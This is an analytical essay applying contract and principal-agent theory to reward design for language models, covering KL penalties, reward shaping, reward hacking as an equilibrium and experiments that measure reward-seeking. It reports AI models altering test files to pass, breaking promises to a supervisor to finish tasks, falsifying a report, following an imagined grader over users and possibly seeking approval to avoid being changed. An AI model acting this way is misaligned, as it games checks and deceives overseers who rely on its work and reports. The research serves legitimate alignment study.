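| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

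Unlike a cost of effort, a KL penalty penalizes the agent for doing what the reference model rarely did, whether or not that takes much work. If the reference model usually reads files from beginning to end, the agent incurs almost no penalty for careful reading. Without any reward, an agent under a KL penalty behaves like the reference model, whereas the basic economic model predicts that an unpaid worker does nothing.

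Group-relative training removes the scale of the reward separately for each task, which discards information about how much each task matters. Suppose a developer values preventing a data loss at 10 and correcting a typo at 1, and one of four attempts at each task succeeds. The rewards are 10, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 0. After normalisation, both groups have advantages of +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure, so the tenfold difference in value is lost.

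What replaces it is a weighting by difficulty. For a pass/fail task with pass rate $p$ and a large group, the average update is proportional to

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

so an extra percentage point on a task that the model already passes 95% of the time counts about 2.3 times as much as one on a task it passes half the time. A developer who wants importance to count can apply the weights after the normalisation, include important tasks more often, or leave out the division.

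### Signals and unmeasured work

The informativeness principle needs a new justification. Holmstrom's proof relied on a better measure reducing the worker's risk, which doesn't benefit a risk-neutral agent. In training, the benefit is that the agent needs fewer attempts to learn. The condition for a useful signal stays the same, and a signal that fails it only adds noise to the reward. Subtracting the group average is a good use of extra information because the results of other attempts at the same task show how hard it was, much as the machine's owner could tell from which part broke whether the repairman was to blame.

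The theorem takes as given how each signal relates to each action the agent might choose. A log of opened files, for example, stops being evidence of reading once training rewards the log and the model learns to open files without reading them. The theorem is still correct, but the designer applied it to a list of actions that left out this one.

The problem of unmeasured work survives with no such change. In the two-task example, with $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the values of the measured and unmeasured work and $k$ for how strongly they compete, the best share without risk aversion is

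$$\alpha^* = p_1 - k\,p_2$$

provided the cost of effort is a real one, such as computing that the developer pays for. With $k = 0.5$ and equal values, the share rises from 0.29 to 0.5, so a risk-neutral agent should get a stronger incentive than a cautious worker. If the unmeasured work is worth twice as much, the best share is zero for both.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same lesson to a self-driving car. A designer can easily reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but has only unreliable measures of whether it makes room for other drivers. It may then be best to weaken the reward for arriving quickly, so that the unreliable measures have some effect on how the car drives.

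### Terms that nobody wrote down

A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and receives a reward for each box. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this with a person hired at a fixed rate per box, whose contract doesn't mention vases either. She walks around the vase, since she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and would probably feel ashamed. Law and custom supply terms that the parties left out of the contract, and both parties count on this when they sign.

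*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* concludes that an AI needs some way to consult the norms outside its reward. A fixed list of values wouldn't be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. A robot rewarded for moving boxes should normally avoid breaking a vase in its path, but breaking it is acceptable if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients.

Their paper dates from 2018, when the standard example was a robot with no information except its reward. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, and the odds formula shows when its existing behavior persists through training. If two actions earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. So a model that breaks the vase 1% of the time will continue to do so at that rate if breaking it brings no advantage. If breaking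 it earns 1 point more, the optimal rate is 2.7% with a penalty coefficient of 1 and 36% with a coefficient of 0.25. The reference model can make up for an omission in the reward only where the reward doesn't favor the opposite behavior, and without the penalty nothing in the objective preserves the model's existing behavior.

People also leave contracts incomplete on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to developers who plan to revise a reward after seeing how the system behaves. With present systems, revising the reward is easier than renegotiating a contract, because the developer can retrain the model without anyone's agreement.

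A 2020 online debate concerned the wider question of whether agency theory can help explain the dangers of advanced AI. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had described a future in which AI systems pursue proxies and gradually gain influence at people's expense. The economist Robin Hanson took this to imply huge agency rents and said that anyone who expected them should explain why AI would be so unlike the cases in a large economic literature. Christiano replied that his scenario needed only ordinary rents and that most of the harm would come later, from what the systems did with their influence.

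Others in the debate doubted that the literature was relevant. Most of its models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent, but the accidents they feared come from actions nobody had thought of. Economists they consulted expected models of unforeseen actions to mostly restate their assumptions. Hanson replied that the conclusions of supply and demand also follow quite directly from the model's assumptions, and the model is still useful.

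Carroll's theorem is a better reply than that one, since it allows for actions the principal hasn't foreseen and its conclusion is far from obvious, though it requires her to observe output itself. Rents are the wrong measure of loss when the payment is a training reward, because the agent has nothing to accumulate. A designer who chooses the reward badly loses the value of work done wrongly or not at all. One suggestion in the debate was to treat computing power as the agent's wage, but that makes sense only for an agent that can keep it and use it for its own ends.

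### Choosing a reward by working backwards

A designer who can predict how the model will respond to any reward can choose the reward accordingly. Wang and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The designer chooses the reward first, aiming to maximize the user's average utility, and the model then adopts the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty.

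Their example is a political question that the reference model answers with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these replies at 1 and 2. If the designer uses these values as rewards, with a coefficient of 1, the neutral reply's share rises to 23%. This is the same calculation as for the gaming answer, except that here the designer wants the rare answer. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise the neutral reply's share to 69% and the user's average utility from 1.23 to 1.69. The designer therefore does better to exaggerate the user's preferences than to state them accurately, because the exaggeration offsets the reference model's tendency to give the left-leaning reply.

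A designer can exaggerate a reward signal without spending more money, so something else has to limit the exaggeration. Wang and colleagues cap the reward at $B$ and prove that the best reward then has only two levels, apart from ties. Answers worth more to the user than a threshold get $B$, and those worth less get zero. The threshold equals the average utility that the resulting policy delivers. Suppose the reference model gives three answers, worth 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If $B/\beta$ is 1, the threshold is 0.81 and both of the better answers get the full reward. If $B/\beta$ is 3, the threshold is 1.48 and only the best answer does. The designer should therefore set a higher threshold when $B/\beta$ is larger.

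The two-level reward looks like the bonus that failed in Carroll's model, where an unforeseen gamble could do just well enough to earn it. It avoids that failure by assuming that the designer knows what each answer is worth, but with an imperfect proxy she doesn't. If the proxy overrates a gaming answer enough to put it above the threshold, that answer gets the full reward. The remaining protection is the cap, which keeps the policy's distance from the reference model at most proportional to $B/\beta$.

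Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of this reward by using it to steer models of 8 billion parameters as they wrote, without retraining them. In one comparison, the average score from a reward model was 2.95 with no steering, 3.10 with the unmodified reward and 3.37 with the shaped one. Normalising the reward by its mean and standard deviation gave 2.65, worse than no steering. The same reward model guided and scored these answers, so GPT-4's ratings are better evidence. GPT-4 rated the shaped version at least as good as the unmodified one in about 67% of pairs. That figure overstates the advantage because it counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would score above 50%. Wang and colleagues leave the use of these rewards in training to future work.

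### Is reward hacking an equilibrium?

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a tool that predicts which aspects of quality an agent will neglect. The idea comes from *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Wang and Huang (March 2026), which applies the multitask model to AI. Their theory has five axioms:

- Quality has several dimensions.
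- The evaluation covers only some of them.
- Training makes the agent respond to the evaluation.
- The agent's resources are finite.
- Tools interact, so that new combinations of tools create new dimensions of quality.

Let $w_i$ be the value of dimension $i$ to the principal and $r_i$ its weight in the reward. The alignment gap $\lambda$ runs from 0, for an agent that has fully absorbed the principal's values, to 1, for an agent that responds only to the reward. The agent then allocates effort as if each dimension had the effective weight

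$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i \quad \text{if graded}, \qquad (1-\lambda) w_i \quad \text{if ungraded}$$

Under Proposition 1, the agent puts less effort into the ungraded dimensions than the principal wants. Dividing every effective weight by $1-\lambda$ gives the ungraded dimensions their correct weights and leaves the graded ones with weights that are too high. Because the effort budget is fixed, the graded dimensions draw effort away from the ungraded ones. The result requires only a positive gap, a positive reward weight and diminishing returns to effort.

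Suppose two dimensions have equal value, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. One of them is graded, with a reward weight of 1. With a gap of 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for the graded dimension and 0.5 for the other. The agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, so the graded dimension gets four times as much effort as the other.

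| Alignment gap | Effort on the graded dimension | Effort on the ungraded dimension | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The proposition is correct, but it doesn't determine the size of the loss, which depends on the gap, a free parameter. With a gap of 0.5, the principal loses only about 5% here. In this theory, "reward hacking" also includes both exploiting a flaw in the grader and doing real work in the wrong proportions, such as spending 80% of effort on the graded dimension.

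The model also can't explain why an agent does too little overall. Extra effort always improves quality and has no downside for the agent until the budget runs out, so the agent always uses the whole budget. Doubling the budget in the example doubles the effort on both dimensions and leaves the split at 80/20. Explaining why an agent opens 11 of 80 files and stops with time to spare requires a different model, in which continuing has a downside or brings no further reward.

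One corollary mistakenly takes a distortion index above 1 to mean too much effort and an index below 1 to mean too little, where the index is a dimension's effective weight divided by its true value. On a fixed budget only relative weights matter, so a dimension's index should be compared with those of the other dimensions, not with 1. Lowering the reward weight in the example to 0.9 gives the graded dimension an index of 0.95, so the corollary predicts under-investment. But the effective weights are 0.95 and 0.5, and the graded dimension gets 78% of the effort, far above the ideal 50%. Even with a reward weight of 0.1, it gets 55%. Wang and Huang's practical advice to rank the dimensions by the index and watch both ends of the list still holds.

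The *reward-lens* version of the index is relative from the start. It scores each dimension by how far its coverage falls short of the best-covered dimension's, so if no test covers honesty, honesty gets the maximum score of 1. But it counts only coverage, not the reward weights or the gap, so it couldn't have produced the 80/20 split. For agents with tools, it also multiplies the scores by a rule-of-thumb factor. With ten tools the factor is about 6.6, which pushes any score above 0.15 to the maximum, so the index can no longer rank most dimensions.

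The rule of thumb reflects Wang and Huang's second proposition, that coverage falls towards zero as an agent gains tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and an evaluation budget is unlikely to grow that fast. Wang and Huang argue that having a single grader judge the finished work as a whole doesn't solve this, because a single score counts as one dimension however the grader arrives at it. Their own model contradicts this argument. If the score in the example were the sum of the two qualities, the agent would divide its effort equally and the principal would lose nothing. A single score is enough if it rises with each kind of quality in the right proportion. Few real graders manage this for long tasks, but that is because the work is hard to judge, not because they give only one number. An experiment could test the theory's prediction that the same model will do worse on ungraded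 aspects of its work when it has more tools.

### When somebody really is paid

The wage model keeps its usual form when the agent receives money and bears costs. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) models an AI agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of doing the work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that this partly conflates agents with the companies that provide them, and that an agent's response to incentives depends on its training. The assumption is reasonable for the companies, because a provider paid by subscription saves money when its model does less, and one paid by the token earns more when its model is wordy.

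The evidence about the agents themselves is weaker. It includes the decline in Claude Code's work on complex tasks, which its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed to two design changes: letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort to medium. A company that pays for computing made those changes, so they don't show that the model prefers work that takes less computing.

How informative a signal is matters in these contracts much as it does in Holmstrom's. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues in which a user wants the provider to use the best of three models but can't see which one the provider used. The user can see the answer's length for free but must pay to check its quality. Under the best contract, the user pays $0.03 for each long answer without checking it, but checks each short answer and pays $0.47 if it is good. This leaves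 the user 14% better off than paying by length alone. But the calculation assumes each model's usual answer length is fixed, and a provider could instruct a cheap model to write more.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) tests linear contracts on trained agents that do bear costs. In one experiment, the agent could use either a 1-billion-parameter or a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. The principal tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds against an agent already trained to respond to contracts, and settled close to the share the theory recommends. This supports the wage model for agents built to fit its assumptions.

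Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, want to apply principal-agent theory to any system in which one model hands subtasks to others. In their example, an employer raises her expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433 by offering a gold miner a $100 bonus for a large find. The hidden information in their argument also exists in these systems, since a supervising model doesn't see everything its helpers see. The bonus is harder to apply because, as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out, a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. A model that has finished training can't spend a bonus, and it receives the offer only as text in its instructions.

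## Do learned agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes?

In economists' contract models, the agent knows the terms, works out what each action would pay and takes the best one. Models of AI agents often keep this assumption, including Sreenivas and Larson's, in which the agent chooses how many tokens to use. But a language model doesn't agree to any terms in training, and the trained model may or may not act as if it knew the terms and chose the best action under them.

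### Reward as payment and reward as reinforcement

Reward can be interpreted as something the agent foresees and tries to get, or as something that strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued for the second interpretation in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his view, an agent can score well throughout training without representing reward or aiming at it.

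Both readings usually predict the same behaviour while the grader stays the same, because training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. Their predictions can differ when the grader changes. Suppose a developer trains the file-reviewing agent with the grader that reads its report, and the agent learns to claim that it reviewed 80 files however many it actually reviewed. The developer then switches to the grader that reads the log.

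| What the developer does | An agent that pursues reward | An agent with trained habits only |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the grader and lets the agent know | Starts opening all 80 files | Goes on claiming 80 files |
| Switches the grader without letting the agent know | Goes on claiming 80 files | Goes on claiming 80 files |
| Resumes training with the new grader | Changes once it works out what now scores | Changes gradually, as other attempts score better |

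Only the first row distinguishes the two agents without further training, so a good experiment has to change what the agent believes about the grader and leave the rest of the agent unchanged.

The readings are compatible, since pursuing reward is one of the habits that training could strengthen. If a model reasons about what the tests check and then passes them, training makes both the reasoning and the resulting code more likely. Working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task, unlike a trick that works on only one kind. For this reason, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, expect longer training to produce more reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

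Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. The boat that circled the lagoon hacked its reward, but there is no evidence that it represented a grader at all. A coding model that habitually marked every difficult test to be skipped would also be hacking without reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model may do honest work as long as it predicts that honest work will score best.

### Rewards for a limited learner

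Contract theory also assumes that the agent finds its best action. Learners often don't, because they explore too little or can't look far enough ahead. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto started from this limitation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They separated the designer's objective from the reward the agent learns from, and searched for the reward under which a given learner did best by the designer's objective. In one simulation the designer cared only about how much of the time the agent wasn't hungry, but the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The agent spent less time hungry when its reward also took account of thirst than when its reward copied the designer's objective.

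For example, an agent might be able to patch a bug at once, which is worth 1 to the developer, or repair it properly, which takes two steps longer and is worth 3. The agent is short-sighted and halves the value of a reward for every step it has to wait. If the rewards equal the developer's values, the agent values the repair at only $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$, so it patches the bug. If the developer raises the reward for a repair to 5, the agent values it at 1.25 and repairs the bug, so the developer gets 3 instead of 1 by overstating the value of a repair. A patient agent would have repaired the bug even if the rewards had equaled the developer's values.

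Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked which added rewards never change the best policy, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their answer was the potential-based rewards mentioned earlier in connection with the boat race. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds, for a move from $s$ to $s'$, the bonus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

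where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each step of delay. Over a whole attempt of $T$ steps the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs, leaving

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the attempt ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form makes a wrong policy look best in some environment.

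For the file review, suppose the potential is the share of files the agent has read, with no discounting. The agent then earns 1/80 for each new file and nothing for reopening an old one. If it stops after 11 files, it loses the 11/80 it has earned, because the potential drops back to zero. A designer who leaves out this deduction changes the task, because the agent then keeps 11/80 for stopping at file 11.

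Potential-based rewards would not correct the short-sighted agent, because they preserve the best policy, and patching is its best policy given how it discounts. They could help an agent that considers only the reward for its next step. If the state "repair begun" has a potential of 2, starting the repair scores 2 and patching scores 1. The designer therefore needs to know how the learner falls short as well as what she wants it to do.

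### A learner that goes by past payoffs

Some learners track how well each action would have paid so far and mostly take the one with the best record, without foreseeing future payments. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) calls these learners mean-based and studies what a principal should offer such an agent if she can change the contract from round to round. The usual guarantee for these learners is "no regret", which means that over many rounds the agent does about as well as if he had stuck to the best single action throughout.

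In the paper's example, the agent can do nothing, work moderately at a cost of 1/6 and succeed half the time, or work hard at a cost of 1/2 and always succeed. The principal earns 1 from each success and can get moderate work by paying the agent a third of that, or hard work by paying two thirds. Either way, the principal keeps an average of 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds, and no fixed contract earns more.

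Now suppose that she pays slightly more than two thirds for the first 600 rounds and nothing after that. The agent's record for each action develops as follows, ignoring the small extra payment:

| Total payoff from always taking this action | After 600 rounds | After 900 rounds | After 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work moderately | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Work hard | 100 | −50 | −200 |

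He works hard for the first 600 rounds, and she keeps 200. When the pay stops, hard work soon has a worse record than moderate work. Moderate work still looks better than doing nothing because of what it would have earned earlier, so he keeps working moderately without pay until the last round. She collects another 300 and finishes with 500, a quarter more than any fixed contract would have given her. He earns 100, then loses it and finishes with nothing.

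The no-regret guarantee didn't protect the agent. No single action, played in all 1,200 rounds, would have earned him more than zero, so he has no regret in the technical sense. Some algorithms meet a stricter standard, "no swap regret", which also requires that the agent couldn't have done better by replacing one action with another wherever he used it. This agent fails that standard, because doing nothing in the rounds when he worked moderately would have saved him 100. Against an agent who meets it, no changing contract beats the best fixed one.

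Guruganesh and colleagues prove that a principal using linear contracts does best against a mean-based learner by paying a fixed share for a while and then nothing. In some problems, both parties gain compared with the best fixed contract. But the principal has to know when the relationship will end. If the example ran for 2,400 rounds, the agent would stop working at round 1,200 and the principal would earn 500, compared with 800 from a fixed contract. Uncertainty about the end date shrinks the advantage she can guarantee.

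A developer pays no wages, so she has little reason to try this on a model in training. The theorems also concern algorithms that choose repeatedly among a few actions, and they don't show that training a large network works the same way. Still, an agent that keeps working after the rewards have stopped may be acting on its record of past rewards, so persistence alone doesn't show that it intrinsically wants to do the job. Persistence shows even less in a deployed model that nobody is updating, because stopping the rewards can't change what it has learned.

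### Incentives described in a prompt

The simplest way to test whether a language model responds to incentives is to describe some to it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) does this with a text game based on Holmström's model of teams. Each agent has a case with several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can't discover the unsafe option in its own case, but it can pay for a query that reveals the one in another agent's case, and then post a warning. An agent that makes this query also gives up the chance to answer an easy local question for a reward of 0.35.

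In the most controlled version there are two agents, and a script plays the other one so that the team succeeds exactly when the model being tested queries. If the model receives a share $\alpha$ of the value of team success and a query costs $k$, querying instead of answering the local question changes its own payoff by

$$m = \alpha - 0.35 - k$$

A model that cares only about its own payoff should therefore query when its share exceeds $0.35 + k$, which is 0.45 when the query cost $k$ is 0.10. The team gains from the query even when the share is below 0.45, but a selfish agent would not make it.

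Malenfant put each model through 3,015 decisions covering nine query costs. Three models switched close to the predicted boundary:

| Model | Mean error in the boundary | Queries when it loses 0.05 | Queries at break-even | Queries when it gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

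Sol behaves much like the textbook agent. The small error for Opus is misleading, because Opus queried in 46.3% of all decisions where it lost by doing so. The rate was only 14.8% just below the boundary, so it must have been higher further down, where Opus lost more by querying. A selfish agent would show the opposite pattern or none.

Claude Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying lowered its payoff. Its query rate never fell below 50% at any query cost, so Malenfant couldn't estimate a boundary for it. Bad arithmetic doesn't explain this, because in a separate check both Fable and Opus identified the higher-payoff action every time. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized sparing the other agent an unsafe choice.

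But Fable wasn't generous in every version of the game. When two copies of a model played without a script, they could earn 0.65 each, minus the cost of querying, if both queried and warned each other, or 0.35 each if both answered local questions, so querying was better for the pair at any cost below 0.30. Fable queried 55.6% of the time when querying was free, 5.6% at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. Sol queried 98.9% of the time at 0.15 and 70.0% at 0.30. These rates come from only 45 episodes at each cost, but Fable's drop is too large to be chance. A model's response to one set of stated payoffs evidently doesn't determine its response to another.

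Malenfant described all of these incentives in a prompt, and none had been part of the models' training. The models received no payoffs, and nothing they did in the game changed them. Sol's results show that it can read a payoff rule and act on it when asked to, but not whether it learned from its own training rewards in the way the theory describes.

Stated incentives also seem to affect choices more than performance. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* reports 240 runs with two language models on 60 personal-assistant tasks and found no detectable effect of incentive wording on success ($p = 0.62$). Giving the models more computing per task raised success in the hardest group from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But more computing lets a model do more whatever its motives, so this isn't an incentive effect in the economist's sense. The result on wording doesn't conflict with Malenfant's,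 because his models had to choose between two actions with different payoffs, while the models here were presumably already trying to complete their tasks.

One part of Malenfant's study comes closer to training. He used GEPA, in which a model reviews its own attempts and scores and then rewrites its instructions. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, this raised team success from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the standard game, the unsafe option is always the one with the highest visible value. The rewritten instructions exploited this pattern, so the agents no longer needed to gather information. When Malenfant kept the instructions but changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% and, with a further change, to zero. The score had been a proxy for agents warning one another. Optimising it removed the warnings, but the score fell only when the pattern changed.

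### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To test whether training produces agents that pursue reward, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about its grader, as in the first row of the earlier table. Sometimes a statement in the prompt is enough. When asked for an odd number, a late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3 model returned 4, because a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. But a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. When GPT-5.5 faced a similar conflict between grader and user, it decided the conflict was a test and sided with the user. This could mean that it cared about the user or that it expected the real grader to reward that choice.

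Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, use synthetic document fine-tuning instead of prompting. They train a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides that treat some false claim as true. The documents describe what various parties prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model has no example to imitate.

They make two copies of the same model. For one copy, the documents say that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the documents say the reverse. Each side's preferences get about 4,600 documents. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, with no preferences mentioned in the prompt. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines the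 result as

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as using comprehensions, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's code has it. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers the feature and the rival party $D$ prefers its opposite. The second term swaps their preferences. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties, 100 points for one that always sides with the grader, and −100 for one that always sides with the rival.

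The documents include a rival because a first attempt, which described only one party's wishes, failed. Models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and wrote comprehensions. Describing two parties with opposing wishes rules out the explanation that a model does what one party wants because it assumes the other party wants it too.

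To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always matched the party the model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training for users was the least successful of the three, so the problem may be with the trained model rather than the measurement.

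### Does training increase reward-seeking?

The main experiment uses four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run in the o3 line that included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. They averaged the results in log-odds, which count a change from 90% to 99% much more than one from 50% to 59%, because a rate already near its limit can't change much further.

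Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap grew between the first checkpoint and the last whichever rival the grader faced, and the estimated probability of a real increase rounds to 1.000 in each case. Pairings without the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more obedient to anyone who appeared in the documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but less certain on a set of programming exercises that the model works through with tools, where its estimated probability was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the rival. Those exercises are closer to the long tasks for which incentive design matters most.

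Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested a conflict between honesty and task completion. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model needs a restricted tool to finish its task but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The model must then break the promise or leave the task undone. One set of documents said the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

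| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. So believing that the grader rewards completion left its behaviour roughly unchanged, and most of the change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. This fits a model that already assumed completion was rewarded. It also means that a reward-seeking model can become more honest when its beliefs about the grader change, though the honesty would last only as long as those beliefs. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking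 well below its original rate. The team suspects that reading so much about honesty itself reduced promise-breaking, regardless of who the documents said wanted honesty.

Training a model to hack also had a large effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that it could pass by altering the test files. On short Python tasks, the grader gap for list comprehensions, averaged over the three rivals, was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the trained one. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the model seems to have learned something more general than how to alter them. For a second model trained to hack, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that this model learned to hack less strongly.

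These results count against the view that training produces only habits, because the late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, although it received no reward for doing so. The results don't refute Turner, who claimed that reward need not become an agent's goal. The early checkpoint, with its gap of 16 points, is a reasonable example of an agent for which reward mostly hadn't become the goal.

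### How far to trust the measurement

The gap might grow only because later checkpoints remember the invented facts better, since they mention them more often in their reasoning. To test this, Højmark and colleagues kept only the attempts in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But on the ten sets of tasks added for the o3 experiment, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts, and none on several sets, so the result comes from a small and unusual sample. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth, because the gap also grows among attempts of similar length.

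Another possibility is that a model with a lot of experience of graders more readily believes that a grader checks quotation marks than that a company's executives have a strict policy on them. The gap would then grow because the leadership documents had become less convincing. When the team asked the checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were, the late one gave slightly lower ratings for every party, and the drop was no larger for the grader's rivals. The team treats this as weak evidence, since a model's stated rating may not reflect what it absorbed in training. It also proposed, but had not run, a test setting the grader against Python's official style guide, to check that the effect isn't just due to graders being closely associated with code.

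In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the researchers list the method's weaknesses more frankly. Fine-tuning on documents produces a new model, and they never compared it broadly with the original to see what else had changed. The method can also teach something other than what the documents say. They once tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn skills if it scored too high on a test, to see whether it would hold back. Sometimes the model concluded that the unlearning had already happened, and did badly because it believed it was no longer capable enough. In other cases, models could recite the invented facts when asked but didn't think of them while working, particularly on harder tasks, so a small gap may mean only that the model didn't recall the facts during the task.

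The evidence for growth comes from a single training run without safety training, so it can't establish how a released model behaves. Anthropic's results for a different family of models are broadly similar. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, although the changes were mostly in style and presentation.

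The coding-style tests also leave a gap for contract theory. Double quotes are no more work than single quotes, so these tests show whose wishes a model follows only when following them takes no extra work. An economist would want to know how much extra work the model will do for a given increase in reward, but none of these experiments varied the size of the reward.

The theory also assumes that the agent knows how the principal will judge the result, but a reward-seeking model has to guess. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise that it is in a safety evaluation but wrongly conclude that the evaluation rewards following instructions, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous one. The model is then responding to an incentive that nobody set. Improving the real grader won't help until the model learns how the grader works, either through further training or by being told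 and believing it.

Reward-seeking may be hard to train away, because no reward scheme can favour a model for not trying to score well. If developers penalise a reward-seeking model for lying, it may learn that graders check for lies in such situations, and keep lying where it expects no check. How serious this would be depends on why the model seeks its grader's approval. It may treat approval as an end in itself, or it may seek approval now to avoid being changed, so that it can pursue something else later. The researchers think the first description fits current models better, but acknowledge that their results are consistent with both. They suggest distinguishing the two by changing a different belief, about whether the grader has any power over what the model can do in future.

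## How does a reward function set how long an agent works?

A language model doesn't tire, so any incentive to stop working has to come from its training. That incentive may come from a discount on late rewards, a penalty for each step or token, a limit that cuts the attempt off, or the chance that further work will spoil a result that already passes. Without any of these, the reward gives the agent no reason to stop while more work could still raise its score. The calculations below find the stopping point with the highest reward, but a real training run may not produce an agent that stops there.

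### Discounting

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a full reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps later is worth $0.99^{100} = 0.37$ now. If the grader would give partial credit of 0.4 for the current work, the agent should stop. With a discount factor of 0.999, finishing is worth 0.90, so the agent should continue.

A discount can also make an agent stop partway through a long job. Suppose each of the 80 files takes nine steps to read, and the reward at the end is the share of files read. At the start, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, stopping after $n$ files has a value of $(n/80) \times 0.99^{9n}$.

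| Files read | Share of files | Discount for the delay | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.040 |
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.041 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

The value peaks at file 11. A different number of steps per file would move the peak. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, the value would keep rising until about file 111, so the agent would read all 80 files.

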